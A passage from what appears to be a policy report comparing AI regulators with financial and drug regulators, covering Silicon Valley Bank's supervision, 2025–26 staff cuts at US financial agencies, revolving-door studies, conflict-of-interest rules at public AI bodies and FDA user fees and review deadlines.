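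The comparison cannot show that hiring regulators makes markets grow. Voters who own shares may demand more protection, and a large financial industry gives a government more to regulate. Jackson and Roe think the influence probably runs both ways. The size of a stock market is also only an indirect measure of honest conduct. Still, the results suggest that legal powers are a poor guide to how much enforcement a country will get, which is a reason for caution about the EU AI Office's long list of powers.

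### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 is a counterexample, because its supervisors had found many of its weaknesses before it collapsed. The bank, based in California, had grown rapidly on deposits from technology companies and had put much of the money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose, depositors rushed to withdraw their deposits, and regulators closed the bank on March 10.

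The Federal Reserve's review lists 31 open findings at the end of 2022, each telling the bank to fix a problem. The most important steps came in the last 16 months:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on how the bank prepared for withdrawals |
| May 2022 | Found serious weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded its management and overall condition |
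| November 2022 | Criticised its modelling of interest-rate risk |
| December 2022 | Told senior Fed officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year |
| March 2023 | Still had an enforcement agreement in draft when the bank failed |

Supervisors could have acted earlier. In autumn 2021 a new team considered a failing grade for the bank's governance, but officials decided they lacked enough support for it because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months before. They postponed the grades until the following August. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. Supervisors had also told the bank in 2021 to expect an agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

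A rule change also delayed stricter supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. In 2018, following a change in the law, the Fed raised the asset threshold for this supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. When the bank crossed the new threshold in 2021, the Fed had no plan for the handover between supervisory teams.

Staffing explains part of the failure. Between 2016 and 2022 the Fed's supervisory headcount fell by 3 per cent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent, so assets per supervisor rose by about 41 per cent. The hours supervisors spent on Silicon Valley Bank fell between 2017 and 2019 as the bank expanded. Its examiners usually came from a group that worked on smaller banks, and may have lacked experience with a bank this complex. The San Francisco Reserve Bank asked for a team of 20 in March 2021 but had 15 by December 2022.

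More and better-qualified staff before 2021 might well have found the problems sooner. They might also have judged the interest-rate risk more accurately, since supervisors still rated the bank satisfactory on market risk in August 2022. But the shortage is a weak explanation for the delays after November 2021, because by then the team knew about serious weaknesses and was held up more by waiting for evidence and agreement than by a lack of staff. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded both that supervisors had underestimated the bank's vulnerabilities and that they had done too little about those they found. The SEC's monitors at Bear Stearns had also known of problems that they did not make the bank fix.

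In the review, the Fed examined its own conduct and partly blamed policies that predated the appointment of Michael Barr, who led the review, as vice chair for supervision. The current vice chair, Michelle Bowman, commissioned another report on the failure. She said its early findings supported a call for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

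### Cuts in 2025 and 2026

American financial regulators are much larger than any AI regulator, but several have shrunk. In fiscal 2025 the SEC had a budget of about $2.1 billion and, before that year's departures, about 5,000 staff. Its staff has since fallen by 18 per cent, according to *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026), a Bureaucracy Times blog post that draws on the agency's budget request. That would leave about 4,100 people. Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the enforcement division alone lost hundreds of employees in two years.

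Bank regulators have also made cuts. In October 2025 Bowman told staff that the supervision division at the Fed's Washington headquarters would shrink by about 30 per cent, to around 350 people, by the end of 2026. The figure excludes most of the Fed's examiners, who work for the regional Reserve Banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, planned in 2025 to cut about 1,250 jobs, a fifth of its workforce.

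The clearest effect so far is a drop in SEC examinations of investment advisers. Bureaucracy Times reports that the agency expects to examine about 11 per cent of them in a year, down from 15 per cent. There are about 16,300 advisers, so that means roughly 650 fewer examinations a year. At the lower rate, the average adviser would go about nine years between examinations instead of less than seven.

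Enforcement has fallen too, though the cause is less clear. The SEC brought 348 actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). That was 22 per cent fewer actions than the year before (Law360, *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*). The agency's leaders say they do not measure success by the number of cases or the money collected. That is reasonable in principle, because fewer but better cases may deter more misconduct, but their position would be more persuasive if they offered another measure.

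New political leadership could have produced much of the fall even with a full staff. Accounting cases usually decline in the first year of a new administration. In 2025, however, formal orders in such cases were on course to fall by more than two-thirds, the largest drop after an inauguration since the 1980s, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC's Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* (2025). Researchers may be able to separate the effect of staff losses from that of new leadership by comparing how often each SEC regional office investigates companies that correct their accounts. This would require some offices to have lost more staff than others for reasons unrelated to local misconduct.

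Any effect on banks will take longer to appear. In the ninth district, thrifts took more risk within months, but many of the failures came years later, so a low number of bank failures in 2026 is little reassurance. The Fed is also reorganising its supervision into five regions and plans to raise the sizes at which banks face tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Higher thresholds would let a smaller staff concentrate on the largest banks, but would also increase the chance that another fast-growing bank gets close attention too late.

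### Reference figures

| Measure | SEC | Federal Reserve supervision | FDIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $2.1 billion, fiscal 2025 | Set by the Fed, not Congress | About $3 billion, 2025 |
| Staff of all kinds | About 4,100 after an 18% fall (estimated) | Headquarters division due to fall to about 350 by the end of 2026, plus examiners at the Reserve Banks | About 5,000 after planned cuts (estimated) |
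| Top technical pay | Own scale, above the general federal one | Own scale, above the general federal one | Own scale, above the general federal one |
| Power to compel | Documents, testimony and inspections; civil penalties through courts or its own proceedings | Examinations, corrective orders and fines | Examinations, corrective orders and fines; can end a bank's deposit insurance |
| Who pays | Fees on securities transactions offset the budget Congress sets | The Fed's own income, and fees from large banks | Insurance premiums from banks |

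## Pay and the movement of staff between financial regulators and firms

The thrift supervisors who resigned in 1983 left because their office moved, but financial regulators more often lose staff to better-paying banks and law firms. Congress has responded by letting a growing number of these regulators pay above the normal federal scale, so finance is a useful guide to what higher public pay can achieve.

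### How pay in finance pulled ahead

Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, compared pay in American finance with pay in the rest of the private sector, excluding farming, from 1909 to 2006. Until the early 1930s, finance workers earned over 50 per cent more on average. The gap shrank after the mid-1930s and had almost disappeared by 1980, but by 2006 finance workers earned 70 per cent more on average.

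Part of that difference reflects education. Among workers with similar education, those in finance earned no more than those in other industries until 1990, but about 50 per cent more by 2006. Up to half of this premium may compensate for less predictable earnings.

The changes followed shifts in regulation. Skilled workers left finance after Congress restricted banking in the 1930s, and returned as it lifted the restrictions in the 1980s and 1990s. Computers and a growing number of new companies raising money also increased the demand for skilled workers, so the timing does not prove that deregulation caused the rise. If it did, the pay gap is partly a result of the rules, and stricter rules could make it easier for a regulator to compete for staff.

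Philippon and Reshef also found that top finance executives earned about 10 times as much as the highest-paid career regulators in 1980 and over 60 times as much in 2005. They argue that regulators could not attract and keep highly skilled finance workers, and that this might explain some regulatory failures. The 50 per cent premium is a better guide to the pay that examiners and analysts give up, because the ratio of 60 is based on executives' pay. The calculation also uses the general federal pay scale for senior officials, but by 2005 several financial regulators could pay more.

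### The SEC's pay rise of 2002

The Federal Reserve has long set its own pay. In 1989, during the thrift crisis, Congress gave other federal bank regulators similar freedom and told them to keep their pay comparable with one another. The SEC stayed on the general federal pay scale until the *Investor and Capital Markets Fee Relief Act* (2002).

According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the Act let the SEC raise some employees' salaries to the level of federal bank examiners, who earned considerably more than the normal civil service scale allowed. The SEC had complained of very high turnover, which it blamed on salaries in the securities industry. The government's personnel office opposed the change because it did not want a patchwork of separate pay systems.

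The SEC's permission to pay staff more did not come with funding. In 2002 it told the Senate that it could now address the pay issues "at the heart of our serious recruitment and retention problems", provided it received continuing funding. It also replaced automatic pay steps with raises based on performance. In a dispute with its staff union, described in FLRA's *Securities and Exchange Commission Washington, D.C. and National Treasury Employees Union*, the SEC predicted that the new system would reduce departures.

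There is little good evidence on whether the SEC's 2002 pay increase reduced turnover or improved enforcement. Comparing turnover before and after 2002 would be misleading because the fall in technology shares had already reduced rival job offers, and the Enron and WorldCom frauds led Congress to increase the SEC's budget. A better test would compare SEC accountants with federal accountants who stayed on the general pay scale.

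Bank regulators' experience suggests that a special pay scale does not permanently solve the problem of retaining staff. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for federal or state bank regulators. They estimate that 88 per cent of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. Some of this decline may reflect omissions from the CVs, because people late in their careers may leave out a short early job. Staff with a master's degree, doctorate or law degree stayed about two years less than others, a large difference when the median stay was six years.

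The SEC's exemption still gives it an advantage over the American AI testing centre. In recent years the SEC has advertised jobs for experienced lawyers at more than $200,000, which is above the pay ceiling for most federal engineers. Congress could give the testing centre a similar exemption, but would also have to fund it.

### Two predictions about staff who hope to leave

An official who wants a job in industry may go easy on possible employers. But the official may instead be tough on them, because winning a difficult case shows skill. The better strategy depends on why firms hire former officials. A firm that wants their contacts has reason to prefer someone its industry likes, while one that wants their expertise has reason to prefer someone who was hard to beat.

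Zheng adds in *The revolving door* that officials may increase demand for the services they will later sell. For example, an official could write rules so complicated that firms need a former official to explain them. Strict regulation is therefore not always evidence that the prospect of an industry job serves the public.

Lucca and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing bank regulators' job moves with the number of severe orders, such as cease-and-desist orders, that their agencies issued in each state and year. Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when and where enforcement was strict, although fewer should have left if officials were trading leniency for jobs. Strict enforcement was also associated with more arrivals, and this estimated effect was about six times as large as the one on departures.

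This is only weak evidence against the idea that officials trade leniency for jobs. When banks are in trouble, regulators issue more orders and hire more people, and the banks need staff who know how to satisfy the regulator. This could happen whatever officials' motives were. The data also do not show whether the officials who left had been strict or lenient. Lucca and colleagues call their own evidence "admittedly naïve". Lucca also worked for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, part of one of the agencies in the sample. They cite a study by Agarwal and colleagues that comes closer to measuring individual conduct, which found that more state regulators moved to the private sector if they had given banks harsher ratings.

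### Securities lawyers in court

Researchers can use court records to link individual officials to their cases. In *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms.

The study used three signs of tough enforcement: larger damages, criminal proceedings alongside the civil case, and charges against the company's chief executive. It did not count wins, because 93 per cent of the cases ended in a settlement.

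The 2014 draft *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Lawyers whose future employers were in the top quarter for number of such cases had obtained 28 per cent more in damages than those whose future employers had a typical number. Their cases were also 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

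The result held after the researchers allowed for education, experience and each lawyer's likelihood of leaving. They did this because more able lawyers might both win larger penalties and get better job offers. They also found some signs of leniency, with weaker enforcement on some measures when the lawyer worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or later joined a firm with many former SEC lawyers. Contacts are probably worth more in both situations.

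The study's largest gap is that it begins only once the SEC has filed a case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do so more discreetly by not bringing a case at all. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached court. The study also excludes rule-making and the supervisors who decide which investigations to pursue.

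### Firms that hire former regulators

*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examined financial firms' executives from 2001 to 2015 and found that the number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24 per cent. Firms paid these executives a premium, and a firm's shares rose by an average of 0.6 per cent more than its industry's on the day it announced such a hire.

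Investors might welcome a former regulator for either expertise or influence, so share prices alone cannot distinguish between the two. Changes in firms' risk after the hire are more informative. In the following quarter, the part of a firm's share-price volatility that did not come from the wider market fell by about 7.5 per cent of its average level. Firms also reduced their debt relative to their capital, partly by paying lower dividends. Risk did not fall in this way when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it, or an executive with no regulatory experience.

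Shive and Forster found little sign of lower fines or less enforcement in the two years before and after a hire. They conclude that if firms and regulators were trading favours, they were not doing so flagrantly. They could still have traded favours that do not appear in public records, such as an examiner choosing not to write up a problem. The new executive may also not have caused the fall in risk, because a firm that has decided to become safer may hire a former regulator as part of the plan.

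### Officials who hold down their own pay

Studies of people who have already left their agency miss officials who still hope to leave. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used a federal restriction to observe these officials. Federal law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on official business for a year after they leave. The rule covers, among others, anyone whose basic pay reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who wants to avoid the restriction can therefore turn down a promotion or a raise to stay below the threshold.

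The researchers examined about 22 million federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021. At some agencies, including the SEC and several bank regulators, far more people earned just under the threshold than the normal spread of salaries would predict. The SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2013, and its cluster appeared only from 2014, which makes the pattern hard to attribute to a quirk of government pay scales.

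The researchers' estimates of its size changed considerably between April and October 2023. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) gives the April figures, and the researchers' own article, *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023), gives the October ones.

| Version | Agencies with a cluster | Share of their staff who responded | Average pay they gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
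| April 2023 | 13 | 32% | 5% |
| July 2023 | 35 | 31% | 15% |
| October 2023 | 33 | 49% | 7.4% |

The existence of the cluster is therefore much more certain than the share of staff behind it. The estimates also rely on people who earn near the threshold, so they provide little evidence about junior staff.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that agencies with a cluster issued fewer rules and imposed less paperwork, which they interpret as leniency. But these agencies differ from others in many ways, and fewer rules may simply suit their work. The SEC provides a better test. After the restriction began in 2014, SEC lawyers above the threshold had less to gain from pleasing future employers, and they brought more enforcement actions. The SEC chair's campaign against minor violations, announced in late 2013, could explain part of the increase if it affected senior lawyers more than others.

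This finding and the study of trial lawyers could both be right, though they seem to contradict each other. Defence firms can see how hard a lawyer fights in court, so toughness there builds a reputation. They learn much less about why an official dropped an investigation, so leniency at that stage does little harm to the official's reputation.

### What a ban on moving would cost

Banning regulators from taking industry jobs after they leave would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also put off applicants who see public service as one stage of a career, and the agency might have to pay more to attract others. Lucca and colleagues warn that limiting moves to industry could make it even harder to attract and keep talented staff, according to Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*.

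Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimated the trade-off with an economic model based on their payroll data. The October 2023 version gives these results:

| Change in policy | Leniency | People willing to work for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the one-year restriction to two years | 0.5% lower | 0.13% lower |
| End the restriction | 1.7% higher | 0.2% higher |
| Double the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient officials | 50% lower | 4.1% lower |

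A longer restriction has little effect in the model because officials can avoid it by staying under the pay threshold. An agency that catches leniency directly loses about a third as many recruits for each percentage point of leniency it prevents. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but on these results an agency should probably put more effort into reviewing its officials' decisions than into lengthening the restriction, for example by having a second team re-examine a sample of dropped cases.

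CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that restrictions should vary with the agency an official leaves and the job they take next. An engineer who joins an AI developer to improve its safety tests poses less risk than one who joins to lobby former colleagues.

Public bodies could also pay staff during a waiting period. Suppose the British AI Security Institute loses 15 engineers a year to developers and pays each of them for six months at an annual salary of £110,000. This would cost £825,000, or about 1.4 per cent of a £60 million budget. But the salary would not compensate the engineers for shares they might have received during those months, and a developer might not hold the job open.

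### Moves between AI developers and public bodies

AI companies have hired officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Cailian Press' *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump administration officials in 2026, one of them to its board, and that OpenAI was also recruiting from the administration. Dardari's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), written for a campaign group, argues that the industry uses such hires to win lax regulation and lucrative contracts. Influence is a more plausible motive for hiring people close to the current government than for hiring former Biden officials, who have fewer allies in office. Companies may hire former Biden officials for their knowledge, or to prepare for a change of government.

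Elizabeth Kelly's move is more closely linked to public testing. She was the first director of the American AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The access agreements the institute signed under her in 2024 covered OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which is some evidence against special treatment of Anthropic.

Rishi Sunak, who as Britain's prime minister set up what became the AI Security Institute, took paid advisory roles with Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs at the time told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office.

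Matt Clifford joined Anthropic while he was chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research, which created a conflict between the two jobs. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that he resigned as chair in September 2026, after safeguards had been in place for five days, and that members of Parliament asked how the arrangement had been cleared. ARIA does not regulate AI companies, but its chair could influence which research receives public money.

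None of these moves is by itself evidence of capture. Hiring former officials is common across American business. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) found that more than half of the 12,869 firms in its data had someone in a top position who had worked for a federal executive agency. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, a researcher would have to show that the future employer had influenced the official's decisions.

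Most of the documented moves involve senior figures, and much less is public about the engineers who run the tests. The engineers' incentives may depend on how visible their work is. If SEC lawyers enforce harder partly to build a reputation, testers at a public body that publishes its evaluations have a similar reason to be thorough. The American testing centre has reportedly stopped publishing results on leading models, which would weaken that incentive.

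People also bring loyalties from industry into government, which matters for the British institute because several of its leaders came from AI companies. The evidence from the SEC is mixed. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in the cases handled by lawyers who had come from private firms. But Kubic, Silva and Toynbee found that SEC staff were less likely to flag errors in a company's accounts when their former accounting firm had audited them, according to McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* says that such loyalties weaken over several years and may outlast the usual one- or two-year restrictions.

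### Conflict-of-interest rules at public AI bodies

The three public AI bodies follow the general rules for government staff, though each may add stricter ones of its own.

| Body | While in the job | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| American testing centre | Staff must avoid matters that affect their own finances or a company with which they are discussing a job. They normally avoid specific matters involving a recent employer for a year. | A lifetime ban on representing others to the government on specific matters they handled; a one-year ban on contacting their old agency for senior staff |
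| British AI Security Institute | Staff must declare relevant interests, and managers can take them off a matter. | Staff may need permission for a new job for up to two years. The government can set a waiting period or forbid lobbying. |
| EU AI Office | Staff must declare conflicts and avoid matters in which they have a personal interest. | Staff must report new jobs for two years. The Commission can forbid a job or set conditions, and senior officials normally may not lobby it for a year. |

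The American post-employment limits come from the federal law that Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied. PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* describes the law's tiers. The limits generally let former officials take a new job but restrict what they may do for the employer. An engineer could leave the testing centre on Friday and start work on the same developer's safety tests on Monday.

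The one-year ban probably does not cover most of the centre's engineers, because its pay threshold, estimated at about $197,000 in 2026, counts only basic pay. The federal salary ceiling is almost the same amount, but about a quarter of a Washington engineer's salary is a cost-of-living supplement, so an engineer at the ceiling has basic pay of only about $147,000. If Congress gave the centre a special pay scale like the SEC's, some of its best-paid engineers could cross the threshold and become subject to the ban.

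The EU's Scientific Panel has a different problem because most of its members have outside jobs. The AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. This excludes developers' employees, who know the most about current models, but it is less clear whether a professor whose laboratory receives money or computing from a developer counts as independent. Published declarations of interests would let outsiders judge such cases, and regular figures on where departing staff go would let them judge conflicts of interest at the three public bodies.

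## Drug regulation paid for by drug companies

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and fees from those companies fund about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. Companies have paid these fees since 1993, long enough for researchers to test whether the money made the agency faster, more lenient or both.

### The bargain of 1992

Since 1938, American law has required companies to show that a new drug is safe, and since 1962 that it works. A company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it, so every month of review delays sales and keeps the drug from patients who might benefit. In 1992, reviews took more than 29 months on average, and 70 per cent of new medicines were first approved abroad, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber is a business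 lobby that supports the fees, but few people on either side of the debate dispute that reviews were slow.

The FDA's reviews were slow because it had too few reviewers and, according to the economist Olson, because it was cautious. An official who approves a dangerous drug may face a congressional hearing, but the deaths of patients waiting for a good drug rarely make the news. By the late 1980s, AIDS activists had made the harm from delays harder to ignore.

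Drug companies were willing to pay for more reviewers, but only if they got faster decisions and Congress did not use their money to replace its own. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave them both:

1. Companies pay a fee with each application, plus annual fees.
2. The FDA spends the money on reviewing drugs, mainly by hiring staff.
3. It aims to complete 90 per cent of reviews by a deadline. This was originally 6 months for "priority" drugs, which offer a major advance, and 12 months for the rest. The 12 months became 10 after 1997.
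4. Congress has to keep up its own funding of the agency.
5. The law expires every five years, so everyone has to bargain again.

The FDA must answer by the deadline, but it can send back a list of deficiencies instead of approving the drug, as Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*. Missing too many deadlines could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*.

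### What the fees bought

The fee for an application with clinical data rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $573,500 in 2004. By 2025 it was $4.3 million, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. That is still small beside the cost of developing a drug, which the Congressional Budget Office estimates at less than $1 billion to more than $2 billion, including the cost of failed drugs.

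The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and had more than 5,000 by the early 2020s. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of that fall to the fee law, based on an estimate of how far approval times would have fallen if the earlier, slower trend had continued.

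Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. The amount of money mattered much more than where it came from, and the researchers argued that taxpayers' money would have had the same effect as the fees. According to the news service HealthDay, staffing had already been rising for about five years when the fees began.

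These findings are compatible, because the fees paid for the staff. But the estimate of 3.3 months cannot hold for large increases in staff. The drug centre added about 1,350 people between 1981 and 2005, which at that rate would have shortened reviews by almost four years, more time than they originally took. The first few hundred reviewers probably made the most difference.

The FDA now has a budget of about $7 billion a year, roughly half of it from fees. Its programme for human drugs costs a little over $2 billion. The pharmaceutical industry spent $83 billion on research and development in 2019, according to the Congressional Budget Office, so it outspends the programme by more than 35 to 1. The FDA can regulate the industry despite this gap because companies pay for the trials and the agency only has to check them.

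### Fees in other countries

Most large drug regulators depend on industry fees even more than the FDA does. The journalist Maryanne Demasi (2022), in the BMJ article *From FDA to MHRA*, gives these shares:

| Regulator | Share of budget from industry fees |
|---|---|
| Australia | 96% |
| European Union | 89% |
| United Kingdom | 86% |
| Japan | 85% |
| United States (human drugs) | 65% |
| Canada | 51% |

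The table does not show that a higher share makes a regulator more lenient. Australia approved more than nine in ten applications, but a high approval rate can also mean that companies submit only their better drugs, or that they apply after another regulator has approved the drug.

How a regulator earns its fees may matter more than how much of its budget they cover. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must pay the FDA whether or not the drug is approved, so the agency loses nothing by refusing a particular application. In one of Europe's approval procedures, by contrast, the company chooses which country's agency leads the assessment, so national agencies that want the fees have a reason to appeal to applicants. An AI regulator would have the same incentive if developers could choose who examined them.

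### Approvals just before the deadline

Daniel Carpenter has done the best-known work on whether the deadlines made drugs less safe. In 2008 he, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the odds of a company later withdrawing a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for other drugs. The odds of a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high.

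The FDA objected that the data contained errors, such as wrong dates and misclassified drugs, and said it found no significant difference when it used its own records. Carpenter's team corrected some of the data and stood by its main conclusion.

Carpenter and colleagues then began a larger analysis by examining the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the fee law, there was no peak in the sixth month. For other drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth month when the deadline was changed to 10. It is hard to explain this pattern without the deadlines.

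They then followed 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. The ranges below are 95 per cent intervals calculated from their published standard errors.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved in the last two months, compared with others | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| New boxed warning | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| End of sales of one form of the drug | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

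The range for withdrawals is very wide because companies withdraw so few drugs. Moving a handful of cases across the cutoff could change the result, so the dispute over individual dates matters.

Carpenter and colleagues suggest that officials rush the last steps, when they settle the wording of the label and consult outside experts. In a 2003 inspector general's survey, FDA staff complained of too little time for these tasks. Drugs with deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs.

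But the drugs that take until the deadline to review may be the difficult ones. If the evidence on a drug is ambiguous, reviewers will argue about it for as long as they can, and the drug may well cause problems later however much time they have. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing drugs for the same disease and adjusting for how new each drug was. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, say that the analysis still left out obvious differences between drugs and contained clear errors. With cleaned data and extra adjustments, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so they were defending an earlier position, as Carpenter was.

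Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who had no part in that dispute, studied 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 (*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, 2017). Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, they counted 123 withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety announcements, affecting 32 per cent of the drugs. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval, HealthDay reported. Drugs approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times as many events as others, a smaller difference than Carpenter found but in the same direction.

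Drugs reviewed in under 200 days had significantly fewer events, so speed by itself does not seem to be the problem. Reviewers may approve a drug quickly because the evidence is clear, which is different from being forced to decide when the evidence is doubtful.

A safety event can occur after approval even if the FDA made no mistake. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no cases, and more reviewers would not change that. Many of the events in Downing's study were probably of this kind, which is a reason to fund the monitoring of drugs in use as well as their review before approval.

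Deadlines almost certainly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Given Downing's result, it is more likely than not that they also made some approvals less safe, but nobody has ruled out the other explanation for that result, which is that hard cases finish late.

### Withdrawals and years of life

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Industry funding of the FDA*, which compared the periods before and after 1992. They found no statistically significant change in the share of approved drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons, which was about 2 to 3 per cent in both periods.

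Philipson, Berndt and colleagues admit that this comparison has little statistical power. If 300 drugs are approved in each period, a rise in the withdrawal rate from 2 to 3 per cent means only three more withdrawals, which could easily be chance. The finding rules out a very large rise in dangerous approvals but not a modest one. The comparison also counts all withdrawals equally, though one drug may harm a few dozen people and another many thousands.

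The team therefore tried to weigh the benefits against the harm:

1. They estimated how much later each drug would have arrived without the fee law.
2. They valued the earlier arrival at $18 billion to $31 billion, counting gains to companies and patients.
3. They divided this by $100,000, a common value for a year of life, to get the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years.
4. For the harm, they took nine withdrawn drugs and assumed that the FDA would never have approved them without the fee law and that they had helped nobody.
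5. They added up the deaths that doctors and companies had reported for these drugs. There were 3,252, which cost about 56,000 years of life.

On these figures the law did far more good than harm. But step 3 depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a year of life. The gain was measured in dollars and the loss in deaths, so a higher value increases only the loss. At $100,000 a year, the loss is $4.4 billion in 1992 dollars, and the benefits are four to seven times as large. At $300,000, the other value the team used, the loss is $13.2 billion, and the benefits are 1.4 to 2.3 times as large.

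Step 5 is weaker still. Doctors report only a fraction of the deaths that drugs cause, particularly when the drug causes something as common as a heart attack. The count includes 1,349 deaths from the painkiller Vioxx. David Graham, an FDA safety official, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If only a quarter of the lower number died, that would be 22,000 people. At the team's average of about 16 years lost per death, Vioxx alone would account for some 350,000 lost years of life, more than the highest estimate of the benefits. The team's "extreme upper bound" on harm was therefore not an upper bound.

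Blaming all of that on the fee law would be just as wrong. The FDA would probably have approved Vioxx without the law, only later. Its maker, Merck, applied on November 23, 1998, and the agency approved the drug on May 20, 1999, three days before the six-month deadline. Nobody knows whether a few more months of review would have led to a stronger warning.

Some of the researchers also had ties to the agency or the industry. Philipson was a senior adviser to the FDA's commissioner for part of the project, and two co-authors worked for a biotechnology company and an investment firm.

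### Money without deadlines

The fee law introduced money and deadlines together, so comparing the years before and after it cannot separate their effects. Other studies come closer to doing so. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith's data include years when staffing rose without deadlines, and approval times were already falling then. The studies of late approvals compare drugs that the FDA reviewed under the same fee system, so dependence on the industry's money cannot explain why the last-minute approvals did worse than the rest.

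Together, these results suggest that extra staff made reviews faster and that the deadlines are the main suspected cause of any harm. A legislature could add staff without setting deadlines, or let the regulator extend a deadline when a case is hard.

The fees did skew the agency's work towards drug review. Until 2002 the FDA could spend them only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs already on sale. Congress also required the agency to keep spending its own appropriations on drug review, so any budget shortfall fell more heavily on other programmes. Later renewals of the law let the FDA use fees for safety monitoring.

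Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen told POGO, a watchdog group, that the fee system had tilted the FDA towards protecting the industry's interests. David Kessler, the commissioner who helped set up the fees, thought they had made the FDA stronger "on balance" but warned of "subtle biases". Even if Carome is right about the agency's attitude, the fees may not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Patients also wanted faster reviews, so it is hard to show that the deadlines moved policy away from the public interest.

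### How the FDA checks a company's trials

Drug companies design, run and pay for almost all the trials on which the FDA relies. That would normally invite deference, but the agency does not accept the results as the company presents them. A review usually goes like this:

1. Before the main trials, the company discusses their design with the FDA and writes down which outcome will count and how it will analyse the data.
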